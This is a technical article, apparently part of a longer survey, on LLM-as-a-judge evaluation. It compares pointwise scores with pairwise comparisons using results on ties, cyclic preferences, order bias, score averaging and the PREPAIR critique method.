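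A small gap also doesn't prove that the answers are equal. An average of 50 scores is fairly precise, so a gap of 0.36 between two such averages is about three times its standard error. Yagubyan reports no significant difference between the two models' scores, but that result is for all 29 questions combined. Each question could have had a clear winner, and the overall difference could still have been insignificant if the models won equally often. Some of the pairwise verdicts probably reflected small but real differences.

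### When ratings and rankings disagree

Several studies have compared the two formats on the same answers. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected judgments of answers written by Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated each answer from 1 to 7 and separately compared pairs of answers in both orders. If its verdict changed with the order, the researchers counted a tie. They checked whether the two formats gave the same result, using 42,000 pairs for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 500 for human annotators.

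| Result | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats agree | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| Ratings tie, comparison picks a winner | 29.7% | 27.5% |
| Ratings pick a winner, comparison ties | 19.4% | 17.5% |
| The formats pick opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

Ratings and rankings disagreed in about 60% of cases. In most of these disagreements, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, which is much less serious than a reversal. But when both formats gave a winner, the winners were opposite 38% of the time for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 34% of the time for people, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

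Bansal and colleagues found that the answers in a pair were closer in quality when the formats disagreed. They suggest that annotators weigh qualities such as accuracy and coherence differently depending on the format. Their evidence on the direction is mixed. According to the abstract, people rate dense answers higher but favour accuracy when comparing, but in one of the paper's worked examples, people preferred the dense answer when comparing and marked it down when rating. Without a correct answer to check against, the disagreement doesn't show which format is better.

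Whether people rate or compare answers can affect which system appears better. In one study, researchers trained one reward model (a model that predicts how good an answer is) on GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. They used each to pick the best of 64 answers to a prompt, and had people judge the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model. When people made comparisons, the chosen answers won 45.1% of the time with the comparison-trained model and 39.2% with the rating-trained one, up from 33.9% with no selection. When people gave ratings instead, the comparison-trained model lost its advantage, with a gain of about 4 points compared with 5 for the rating-trained model. A study may therefore favour pairwise methods if its standard is human comparisons, and pointwise methods if its standard is human ratings.

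Newer judges also give scores that conflict with their own pairwise comparisons. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave judges six answers to each of 650 questions. The answers came from six models of very different ability in an easy set, and from a single model in a hard set. GPT-5-Chat's scores and comparisons agreed on 78% of the easy pairs but only 42% of the hard ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 69% and 33%.

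One experiment in that study supports the idea that a judge needs a fixed criterion. Feng and colleagues suspected that judges change their criteria from one pair to the next, so they had a judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair of answers. The share of verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places fell by 16% in relative terms. The judge was still comparing answers, though, so a stable criterion doesn't require pointwise scoring. A pointwise judge could also change its criteria from one answer to the next.

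### Preferences that go in a circle

Shifting criteria can also produce cyclic, or non-transitive, preferences, which don't fit any ranking. Suppose a judge compares three answers to a question about how vaccines work. It might prefer A to B because A is more precise, B to C because B is clearer, and C to A because C is more enjoyable to read. Each verdict is reasonable, but together they leave no best answer.

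Scores can't rank answers in a cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must score higher than C. This consistency doesn't show that the scores are any good, since random numbers would also give a consistent ranking.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often cycles occur. They had each judge compare three models' answers in pairs, using instructions from AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, and averaged its preferences over both orders. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were non-transitive for about 4% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in ability, and for 8.5% when they were close. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% whichever models it judged.

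A judge that guesses will produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are cycles. GPT-3.5 Turbo did little better, and order effects changed at least one of its three verdicts on more than 96% of instructions. GPT-4 Turbo produced some cycles even when swapping the answers changed none of its verdicts, so order effects are only part of the cause.

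Other studies report broadly similar rates. Tripathi and colleagues found non-transitive preferences in 10.8% of samples with Llama 3 8B as the judge and 7.6% with the 70B version. In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues found at least one contradiction in 7% of four-answer sets for Llama 3.1 70B, 12% for GPT-4o and 32% for Llama 3.2 3B. With five answers the figures were 15%, 24% and 55%, partly because a set of five contains ten groups of three answers, compared with four groups in a set of four.

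Most of the contradictions in *TrustJudge* involved ties. A judge might call A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefer A to C. This isn't necessarily irrational. If A is slightly better than B and B is slightly better than C, each difference may be too small to detect, while the difference between A and C is large enough.

The results from Feng and colleagues suggest that true cycles are a small part of the problem for newer judges. Comparing six answers in both orders gives 30 verdicts per question, and the researchers counted the fewest that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.1 changes on the hard set. Its verdict changed with the order in a quarter of the 15 pairs, and each of those contradictions needs at least one change, so they account for at least 3.75 changes. Making the preferences transitive took only about 0.3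 more per question.

Cycles matter more when there are many items to rank. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, had three small open-weight models decide which of two households needed housing more urgently, or which of two emergency patients should come first. There is a quick way to count the cycles in such data. In any group of three without a cycle, exactly one item beats both of the others. If item *i* wins *s*<sub>i</sub> comparisons, it plays that role in *s*<sub>i</sub>(*s*<sub>i</sub> − 1)/2 groups. Subtracting these from the total number of groups leaves the cycles:

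cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s<sub>i</sub>(s<sub>i</sub> − 1)/2

In the vaccine example, each answer wins once, so the sum is zero and the formula gives one cycle.

If the judges followed a Bradley–Terry model with items spaced evenly in quality, the share of groups with a cycle would fall quickly as the list grew, because most groups would contain items far apart in quality. In the experiments, the share stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the models contradicted themselves even when items differed clearly in quality. The rankings still became more repeatable as the list grew, because each item took part in more comparisons. Fewer cycles didn't guarantee a more repeatable ranking, since Llama produced the fewest cycles on every dataset but Qwen's rankings were the most repeatable.

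Cycles may also cancel out in a benchmark average. When Xu and colleagues compared 20 models by their average win rates, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, they found no cycles. The objection therefore matters more when a judge chooses among several answers to one question than when it ranks systems over many questions.

### The cost of comparing every pair

Each of *n* answers can meet *n* − 1 others. That counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs.

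| Answers | Pointwise scores | Comparisons, one order | Comparisons, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 15 | 30 |
| 30 | 30 | 435 | 870 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 9,900 |
| 500 | 500 | 124,750 | 249,500 |

Pairwise comparison costs little for small sets. Feng and colleagues used 19,500 comparisons for 650 questions and put the cost at less than $7 with a cheap model. Scoring each answer once would take 3,900 judgments. The difference becomes serious with hundreds of items, and Pokharel and colleagues compared only 40% of the pairs in their full datasets to keep the number of calls manageable.

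Comparing every system with one fixed baseline needs far fewer comparisons than comparing all the pairs, since the number grows only in proportion to the number of systems. But the choice of baseline affects the ranking. Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. Comparing all the pairs and fitting a Bradley–Terry model brought the ranking slightly closer to human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. With a correction for answer length, the rank correlation rose from 0.950 to 0.964.

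Xu and colleagues also tried a tournament in which each new model is compared with opponents whose ratings are close to its own. Adding a model to a leaderboard of size *M* takes about log<sub>2</sub> *M* opponents, or five for a leaderboard of 20, and the rankings matched human votes almost as well as those from a full set of comparisons. Pointwise scoring still takes less work, because a new model needs only its own scores and nobody has to choose its opponents.

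## Whether the advantage of comparison is only a matter of ties

Suppose a pointwise judge gives two programs 5 out of 5, but only one of them works. The judge may have missed the bug, in which case showing it both programs together may help. Or it may have detected a weakness too slight to lower the score to 4, so the scale was too coarse to show the difference. A finer way of reading the scores might then do as well as comparison, without the order effects.

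### Half credit for ties

The CodeJudgeBench results allow a first test, because Jiang and colleagues report how often each pointwise judge was right, wrong or tied. Call these percentages C, W and T. Counting ties as failures gives an accuracy of C, and half credit for each tie raises this to

C + T/2

Leaving the ties out altogether gives the accuracy on decided pairs:

C / (C + W)

When QwQ-32B scored the programs separately, it ranked 46.09% of pairs correctly (C), ranked 7.32% wrongly (W) and tied 46.59% (T). Counting each tie as half correct gives an accuracy of 46.09 + 23.30 = 69.4%, and leaving out ties gives 46.09/53.41 = 86.3%. When it compared the programs directly, it was right on 76% of the same pairs, and on 76.9% of the enlarged set. The table also includes another strong judge and two weak ones.

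| Judge | Ties count as wrong | Half credit | Decided pairs only | Pairwise, same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 46% | 69% | 86% | 76% |
| Qwen3-14B | 46% | 69% | 86% | 75% |
| DeepCoder-14B | 27% | 55% | 62% | 66% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21% | 45% | 40% | 67% |

Comparison still leads for all ten judges when ties get half credit, but its average lead falls from 36 percentage points to 11. About two thirds of the reported gap therefore comes from counting ties as failures.

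When QwQ-32B scored responses, it gave different scores to only about half the pairs, and those were probably the ones with the most obvious bugs. In comparisons it had to answer for every pair, including the hard ones. The 86% for decided pairs therefore doesn't mean that it judges better when it scores.

To match its pairwise accuracy P, a pointwise judge would have to get (P − C)/T of its tied pairs right, assuming its decided pairs stay as they are. For QwQ-32B this is (76 − 46.09)/46.59, or 64%. Eight of the ten judges would need between 63% and 73%. That is well above chance but far from perfect, so these judges could close the gap with a moderate amount of information about the tied pairs that their scores don't show.

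For the other two models, breaking ties correctly could barely close the gap, or could not close it at all. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B would need to get 97% of its ties right to match its pairwise accuracy. R1-0528-Distill-Qwen3-8B would fall short even if it got them all right, because its ties and the pairs it already ranked correctly add up to about 70% of pairs, and its pairwise accuracy is 72%. It had put the wrong program ahead in 31% of pairs, and breaking ties can't correct those.

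### How a mean breaks a tie

The mean of the score distribution can reveal a difference between two answers that have the same most likely score. In the earlier example, both answers' most likely score was 7, but their means were 7.1 and 7.4.

The judge also gives some probability to words that aren't scores. *TrustJudge* therefore rescales the probabilities of the valid scores to add up to 1 before taking the mean.

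Someone who can't see the probabilities can approximate the mean by having the judge score each answer many times. In that example, single random scores for the two answers would tie 42% of the time, but averages over many scores would approach 7.1 and 7.4.

Two responses will nearly always have different mean scores, even if the difference is only noise. The test is therefore whether the better response has the higher mean more than half the time when the most likely scores tie. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, the 2025 study by Wang and colleagues that compared the mode with the mean, ran this test on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected response. On a scale from 1 to 9, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean was right on 72% of those. Llama 3.1 8B's tied on 35%, and the mean was right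 on 69% of those.

Breaking ties accounts for nearly all of the improvement. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 84.0% with the most likely score, counting ties as half right, to 88.0% with the mean. Ties made up 17% of pairs, so being right on 72% of them instead of 50% adds 0.22 × 17, or 3.7 points. On pairs where the most likely scores differed, the two methods were about equally accurate.

The next table compares pointwise and pairwise results on RewardBench. The pointwise judges wrote no reasoning. The pairwise results also use the judge's probabilities, averaged over both orders of the responses. Each pairwise figure is the better of two results, one with written reasoning and one without.

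| Judge | Likeliest score | Mean score | Pairwise choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 63.9% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 69.7% |

For GPT-4o, using the mean score instead of the most likely score closed more than half of the gap with pairwise comparison. Comparison still led by 93.6% to 88.0% on the reasoning questions, but the two formats were level on the hard chat questions. The three smaller judges did better with mean scores than with pairwise choices. Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge must be fairly capable to make use of a second answer in the prompt.

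So GPT-4o's tied scores contained hidden information, and comparison still had a modest lead after that information was used. The lead was largest on the questions most like code. But all four judges date from 2024 or earlier.

### Finer scales

Asking for scores on a finer scale, a simpler remedy, did not reliably reduce ties when Wang and colleagues repeated their test with a scale from 1 to 99. The share of pairs on which GPT-4o's most likely scores tied rose slightly, from 17% to 20%, and its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. Llama's ties fell from 35% to 24%, still far more than 99 possible scores should produce. A model can favour a few familiar numbers however many the prompt allows. The finer scale did help when the software calculated the mean and then rounded it to a whole number, which cut GPT-4o's ties from 16% to 3%.

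Ties also occur when the judge sees both answers. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash score two attempts at a task in one prompt. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on work at a computer's command line. With whole-number scores, 27% of the pairs tied. Jiang and colleagues may be right that the ties in CodeJudgeBench arise partly because the judge sees one program at a time, but a coarse score produces many ties even when the judge sees both.

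In one pair of attempts, the judge detected a flaw that the scoring scale obscured. An agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. In one attempt, it waited five minutes for the original query to finish and checked that the new query gave the same result. In the other, it stopped the original query before it finished, ran it on a modified copy of the database and compared against that result. The second attempt failed the hidden test. Gemini 2.5 Flash noticed the flawed check in its reasoning but described it mildly, and usually gave both attempts the same score. Kwok and colleagues repeated the judgment 100 times.

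| How the score is read | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Wrong attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest score, 1–5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Mean, 1–5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Mean, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

If ties get half credit, accuracy rises from 56% to 69% and then to 77%. The table also shows why accuracy on decided cases is misleading. The coarse score was never wrong when it named a winner, but it tied 88 times. The mean on the same scale was wrong 31 times because it named a winner every time. A user who can act on "no preference", such as by running more tests, might prefer the 88 ties to the 31 errors.

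### Written reasoning can bring the ties back

A judge that explains its reasoning before scoring usually has a narrower score distribution. Suppose a judge is unsure whether `largest` has to handle negative numbers. If it scores at once, it puts some probability on 5 and some on 1. If it reasons first, it may write that the list could contain only negative numbers and that the function then fails. The score depends on that sentence, so the judge now puts nearly all its probability on a low score. Another run might conclude that negative numbers don't matter and end with a 5. The uncertainty now appears as differences in reasoning between runs, so the score distribution from a single run doesn't show it.

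Wang and colleagues found that, on the nine-point scale, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution averaged about 0.8 points without written reasoning and 0.3 points with it. As the distribution narrows, the mean moves towards the most likely score, so two answers with the same most likely score get almost the same mean. Across the four judges, leaving out the reasoning raised pointwise accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points when the mean was used as the score, but by only 1.4 when the most likely score was used. Most of the benefit went to the small judges, and GPT-4o's accuracy with the mean rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

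This is awkward for judging code because the best judges in CodeJudgeBench were reasoning models, and nobody would want to give up their reasoning for a wider distribution. Wang and colleagues tested brief explanations by models that weren't trained to reason at length, so their result doesn't justify giving up that reasoning. It is better to let the judge reason several times and average the scores, which restores the variation between lines of reasoning. In the Terminal-Bench experiment, averaging 16 whole-number scores cut ties from 27% to 5.5%.

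Averaging may also be the only option with the strongest models. Kwok and colleagues point out that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 don't provide the probabilities behind their scores. To work around this, they passed GPT-5.5's written reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash and took the mean of Gemini's distribution, which raised accuracy from 74.9% to 80.1%. But the 74.9% counts ties as misses, and 10.9% of pairs tied. Giving ties half credit raises it to 80.4%, so the second model did no better overall than GPT-5.5's own scores with ties broken at random. Since a weaker model did the final scoring, the result doesn't show how informative GPT-5.5's own probabilities would be.

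### A hundred points and twenty scores

The largest direct test of the tie explanation is Eddie Landesberg's *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, from March 2026. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100, without giving an explanation. It used only about 20 different scores, roughly as many as if it had kept to multiples of five. Two responses to the same prompt tied 66.5% of the time, compared with only 16.1% under the study's reference scores. For 99% of prompts, at least two responses shared the top score.

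Landesberg measures the cost of this by recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (average quality of the judge's picks − average quality of random picks) / (average quality of the best responses − average quality of random picks)

If random picks average 0.60, the best responses average 0.80 and the judge's picks average 0.65, recovery is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. A judge no better than chance has 0% recovery, and one that always finds the best response has 100%. Picking responses by GPT-5's scores gave 21.0% recovery.

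The study's test of both formats on the same 7,000 pairs, with GPT-5 as the judge, gave these overall results.

| Measure | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Right when it named a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Accuracy with half credit for ties | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Most of this gain comes from pairs whose scores tied, but comparison also corrected some pairs that scoring had put in the wrong order. Comparison was right on 78.5% of the tied pairs and 81.1% of all pairs, so it must have been right on more than 81.1% of the pairs with different scores. Scoring was right on only 75.2% of the pairs with different scores.

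Other features of the test may have contributed. The two prompts listed slightly different criteria, and only the pairwise prompt asked for a confidence rating. The set also included 500 easy pairs in which one response was deliberately unhelpful, which raised recovery in both formats.

Two further results in the study suggest that finer scores alone wouldn't have matched comparison. In the first, Landesberg kept the noise in the scores fixed and varied the number of possible values. Recovery was 57.6% with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 values and 40.8% with five. Having only 20 possible scores therefore reduces recovery only slightly by itself, though a five-point scale like the one in CodeJudgeBench reduces it much more. GPT-5 probably had so many ties because it gave most responses one of just a few scores.

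In the second, the judge scored each response to 500 prompts five times. Averaging the scores cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Breaking so many ties should have helped more if they had hidden clear preferences, although five scores give only a rough average.

The advantage of comparison disappeared in a stricter test, in which the judge compared all six pairs among four responses. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1 mini's recovery was 12.3% with comparisons and 26.2% with scores. On 40 prompts, GPT-5's was 68.6% with comparisons and 79.8% with scores. Both samples are small, and the GPT-5 sample must differ from the main benchmark in more than size, since GPT-5's recovery with scores was only 21.0% on that benchmark. Still, a large gain on separate pairs doesn't guarantee a better choice among four responses.

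### Yes or no instead of a score

CodeJudgeBench left open whether comparison would beat a plain verdict on correctness. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDeepThink*, tested this with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 500 pairs of programs for olympiad training problems, each pair with one correct program and one wrong one. When the model judged programs separately, it accepted 96.4% of the correct ones but rejected only 62.2% of the wrong ones. It was right about both programs in 59.2% of pairs when judging them separately, and right in 86.2% when comparing them.

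The 59.2% again treats every tie as a failure, and the published figures are enough to work out the rest. The judge accepted the correct program in 96.4% of pairs, and in 59.2% it also rejected the wrong one, so it accepted both in the remaining 37.2%. It accepted 37.8% of the wrong programs, which leaves 0.6% of pairs in which it accepted only the wrong one. In the last 3.0% it rejected both. Half credit gives

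59.2 + (37.2 + 3.0)/2 = 79.3%

Comparison's lead over pointwise scoring shrinks from 27 points to 7. The judge rarely got a pair backwards, and most of its errors came from accepting both programs when one had a bug. Singh and colleagues describe the same leniency in models that score their own solutions one at a time.

A judge's yes/no verdict can also vary from run to run. A program that the judge accepts in 13 runs out of 14 is more likely to be correct than one it accepts in nine, though both might pass on a single run. Zhou and colleagues used repeated verdicts as a baseline. For each of 64 hard problems, they asked for 14 separate verdicts on each of 20 candidate programs and chose the program with the most acceptances. The chosen program was correct for 26% of the problems.

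The paper contrasts this with 50% for its own method, but that figure comes after three rounds in which the model rewrote the programs. Before any rewriting, comparison picked a correct program for 23% of the problems. So on the same candidates, repeated verdicts did about as well as comparison, but they took 280 verdicts per problem against 40 comparisons. In a different baseline, the model revised its programs without comparing them. Eight verdicts per program then found a correct one for 41% of problems, against 50% for the full method. The two pools of programs were of similar average quality but not identical.

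### Results from outside code

A stronger judge doesn't necessarily give more informative scores. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two judges, Flash-Lite and the stronger Flash, on descriptions of simulated landings, with half credit for ties. Comparison beat scoring for both judges, and by more for Flash. Flash was 1.4 points better than Flash-Lite at comparing descriptions but 1.8 points worse at scoring them, because it gave most of them either 0 or 9. Half of the pairs formed from its scores tied, which concealed its improved judgment.

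*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) found the opposite overall result. On social-science texts, pointwise scores averaged by probability tended to agree with human judgments better than pairwise prompts did, at lower cost. This was despite the human judgments coming from comparisons, which might be expected to favour the pairwise judge. For that kind of text, scoring each item alone seems to lose nothing when the scores are averaged by probability.

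### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these studies uses a strong current judge and answers of known correctness while varying the scoring scale independently of whether the judge sees the second answer. A decisive test would use one such judge and one set of program pairs to collect coarse scores, fine-grained scores averaged over repeated runs, an estimated probability that each program is correct, and comparisons in both orders. Each method would get the same amount of computation, since averaging 16 scores gives a judge far more chances to find a bug than a single comparison does.

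The test should also have the judge score both programs on the fine scale in one prompt. If these scores are more accurate than fine-scale scores given separately, seeing the second program helps. If both sets of scores are as accurate as comparison, the advantage of comparison came from reading the scores too coarsely.

The results should give accuracy separately for pairs that the coarse scores had tied and pairs they had separated, because only the second group can show whether comparison corrects real errors. The set should also include some pairs in which both programs work and some in which both fail. A tie is the right result for these pairs, as it was for the equally good answers in the distractor tests, so a method that always picks a winner would get them wrong.

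## When each format judges better, and attempts to combine them

Results for the two formats also depend on how the answers in a pair differ. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested ordinary pairs of chatbot answers, where the better answer is often obviously more helpful, and pairs designed to mislead, where the worse answer looks more impressive. Comparison usually did better on the ordinary pairs and scoring did better on the misleading ones, so the researchers tried to combine the two formats.

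### Ordinary pairs and misleading pairs

The ordinary test used 1,131 human judgments of first-turn answers from MT-Bench. The misleading pairs came from LLMBar (Zeng et al., 2024), which tests whether judges notice when an answer doesn't follow its instruction. LLMBar has 319 adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer looks good but departs from the instruction, and 100 natural pairs.

In one adversarial pair, the user asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The better answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and plans its path. The worse one lists nine uses of AI, from self-driving cars to fraud detection, although the user asked for one example.

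| Judge | MT-Bench: scores | MT-Bench: comparison | LLMBar natural: scores | LLMBar natural: comparison | LLMBar adversarial: scores | LLMBar adversarial: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 61% | 81% | 82% | 52% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | – | 84% | 83% | 61% | 49% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 67% | 91% | 87% | 78% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 55% | 68% | 93% | 95% | 83% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 69% | 96% | 97% | 88% | 86% |

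On MT-Bench, GPT-4o agreed with people on 69.4% of pairs when it compared answers and 52.3% when it scored them. On the adversarial pairs, scoring did better, at 87.8% to 85.9%, a difference of six pairs. Comparing hurt weaker judges much more. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 36% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have favored the worse answers because of the features that made them look good. Llama 3.1 8B did better with scoring on MT-Bench too, by 12.6 points according to a chart in the paper, so it doesn't fit the pattern.

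The contrast between MT-Bench and LLMBar is flawed because the two used different pointwise scoring. On MT-Bench, the judge gave each answer a whole number from 1 to 5, and two equal scores meant a tie. On LLMBar, each answer's score was the mean of the judge's score distribution, which breaks nearly all ties. Ties could therefore explain much of GPT-4o's poor pointwise result on MT-Bench.

The natural pairs in LLMBar help separate the two explanations because the researchers calculated results for them in the same way as for the adversarial pairs. Averaged across the five judges, scoring and comparison were nearly level on the natural pairs, at 89.0% and 88.8%, but scoring led on the adversarial pairs, 72.5% to 63.3%. Comparison's weakness on misleading pairs is therefore not caused by how the results were calculated. Its advantage on ordinary pairs is less certain, because it disappeared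 on the natural pairs, where both formats used the finer method.

Jeong and colleagues also used mean scores on 358 chat pairs from RewardBench, none of which allowed a tie. Comparing responses was more accurate than scoring them for all four judges, but for GPT-4o the difference was only 93.9% to 90.2%. On the 68 pairs that came from MT-Bench, which had fairly clear winners, GPT-4o made no errors when scoring and one when comparing.

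The gap on misleading pairs also depends on the wording of the prompts. When GPT-4 paraphrased the prompts, GPT-3.5 Turbo's deficit in pairwise comparisons shrank from 16 points to 4.

### Correct criticism and a wrong verdict

To find out why comparison failed, the researchers had a judge list the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing. They then read 100 of its wrong verdicts on adversarial pairs. In 64, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it chose.

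Jeong and colleagues conclude that the judge can detect the flaws, but that comparing the answers keeps it from taking them into account. They compare this to a job interview, in which an interviewer choosing between two candidates may pick the more fluent speaker over the more skilled engineer.

However, the prompt required at least one weakness for each answer, so a judge that treated a flaw as trivial would still have listed it, along with a weakness in the better answer. The 64 cases show that the judge often identified the flaw but gave it too little weight, but they don't show that judging the answer alone would have increased that weight.

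Some of the verdicts may also be defensible. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to write a witty headline summarising a study that links spinach to higher intelligence. Human graders preferred a headline with the question "The New Brain Food, or Just Another Leafy Green?" The judge preferred one that begins "Spinach It To Win" and includes the claim that spinach can boost brain power. The judge's choice is arguably the better summary.

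### Separate critiques before a comparison

If a judge describes an answer more accurately when it sees that answer alone, it could critique each answer separately and compare them afterwards. Jeong and colleagues call this method PREPAIR. The judge first reads the instruction and answer A and writes a short critique without giving a score. In a separate prompt, it does the same for answer B. The judge then receives both critiques in a final prompt and chooses the better answer.

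In the example about artificial intelligence, GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the list of nine uses when it compared both answers, praising the list's breadth. When it evaluated the list alone, it identified that the instruction asked for a single example and then chose the vacuum cleaner answer.

PREPAIR makes the judge critique each answer in turn and hides the other answer while it does so. To separate the effects of these two changes, the researchers added a control in which the judge also critiques each answer in turn but sees both. Any gain from PREPAIR over this control should come from hiding the other answer. These are the results on the adversarial pairs.

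| Judge | Scores | Plain comparison | Control: both answers in view | PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 38% | 54% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | – | 41% | 43% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 49% | 61% | 71% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 69% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 78% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 86% | 86% |

The paper reports an improvement of 24.48% over plain comparison, which can be misleading because it is the average of six relative gains. In percentage points, the average gain is 11.1. The control gained 3.1 points, so about 8 points came from hiding the other answer. Strong judges benefited much less. GPT-4o gained 0.3 points, all of which the control gained too, and both GPT-4 and GPT-4o did better by simply scoring the answers.

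On MT-Bench, PREPAIR beat pointwise scoring for all four judges tested. Compared with plain pairwise comparison, it made almost no difference for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, but GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 each did about 3 points worse with it.

A judge can also improve without separate critiques, by writing its own criteria for a question before comparing the answers. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on adversarial pairs from 36% to 54%, about the same as with PREPAIR. Using both methods raised it to 58%. This result and the shared rubrics that Feng and colleagues tried both suggest that judges err partly because they choose their criteria after seeing what each answer does well.

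PREPAIR needs an extra judge call to critique each answer, but the judge can reuse that critique in every comparison involving the answer.

### The same method with 25 models

In *REIFE*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested PREPAIR and 14 other ways of prompting a judge, using 25 open-weight models and four sets of human judgments, including LLMBar and MT-Bench. PREPAIR had the highest average accuracy, but it ranked seventh when the researchers paired each method with the model that suited it best. Weaker models generally gained more from elaborate methods, which fits the small gains for GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

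The study can't show whether comparison beats scoring, because every method ended in a comparison, but it does show how much the wording of a comparison prompt matters. GPT-4o was right on 84.5% of the adversarial pairs with LLMBar's short prompt, which includes rules against common biases, and on 70.2% with AlpacaEval's prompt. On MT-Bench, the AlpacaEval prompt did better, 83.7% to 79.8%. The 14-point gap between the two prompts on adversarial pairs is large, since switching from comparison to scoring moved GPT-4o's accuracy on such pairs by only 2 points in Jeong and colleagues' experiment.

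With the short prompt, o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, had the highest accuracy on the adversarial pairs, at 88.6%. GPT-4o reached 87.8% by scoring the same pairs in the other study. A judge that reasons at length may therefore be able to compare misleading answers without losing much accuracy, although one model is little evidence.

### The order of two answers

The order of the answers can also affect a pairwise judgment, whether or not either answer is misleading. In CodeJudgeBench, Jiang and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy differed by up to 14 percentage points depending on whether the correct program came first or second.

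The direction of the effect varied by judge and task, so no single correction would work for all of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1-32B, a reasoning model trained to judge, favoured the second response on all three tasks. Qwen3-32B judged new programs more accurately when the correct response came first, but repairs more accurately when it came second. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate judge, showed the smallest effect.

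A gap in accuracy also understates how often verdicts change. Suppose a judge must pick a winner and sees every pair in both orders. Let *r* be the share of pairs it gets right both times, *f* the share where it picks whichever response comes first, and *s* the share where it picks whichever comes second. Then

accuracy with the correct response first = r + f

accuracy with the correct response second = r + s

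The accuracy gap is *f* − *s*, but the share of verdicts that change is *f* + *s*. If *r* is 64%, *f* is 20% and *s* is 6%, the two accuracies are 84% and 70%, so the gap is 14 points, but the verdict changes on 26% of pairs. If *f* and *s* were both 13%, the gap would be zero and the verdict would still change on 26% of pairs.

Balancing the orders removes the systematic advantage. In both examples, the average accuracy over the two orders is *r* + (*f* + *s*)/2, or 77%. Of those 77 points, 13 come from pairs on which the judge contradicted itself, and random guessing on those pairs would score the same on average. A benchmark can average over such pairs, but a developer who needs to choose one of the two programs still has no usable verdict.

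### Order effects in benchmark rankings

In a benchmark, an order effect can be larger than the improvement a researcher wants to detect. In Anand's pairwise experiment, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7.0 points.

Going first gave systems an average advantage of 8.6 points, but the advantage had a standard deviation of 7.3 points across systems and reached 25 points for one of them. Because the advantage varies this much, a benchmark that always puts the baseline second can change the ranking of systems as well as inflate their win rates.

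Anand audited papers that compared systems with LLM judges and found that only 15.9% controlled the order of the answers. The rate among pairwise studies is probably higher, since some of the papers used pointwise scores and had no order to control.

Even with balanced orders, a small difference may be too small to detect. If *V*<sub>δ</sub> is the variance of the error in a system's average result, the smallest difference that stands out from the noise at the usual 95% level is

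1.96 × √(2V<sub>δ</sub>)

For one judge, Anand estimates this at 19.1 points of win rate with 30 questions, 10.1 with 500 and 9.8 with 805. More questions don't reduce the judge's favouritism towards particular systems, which has a variance of about 0.0011 in Anand's balanced data. Even with unlimited questions, it would therefore still be about 9 points (1.96 × √0.0022).

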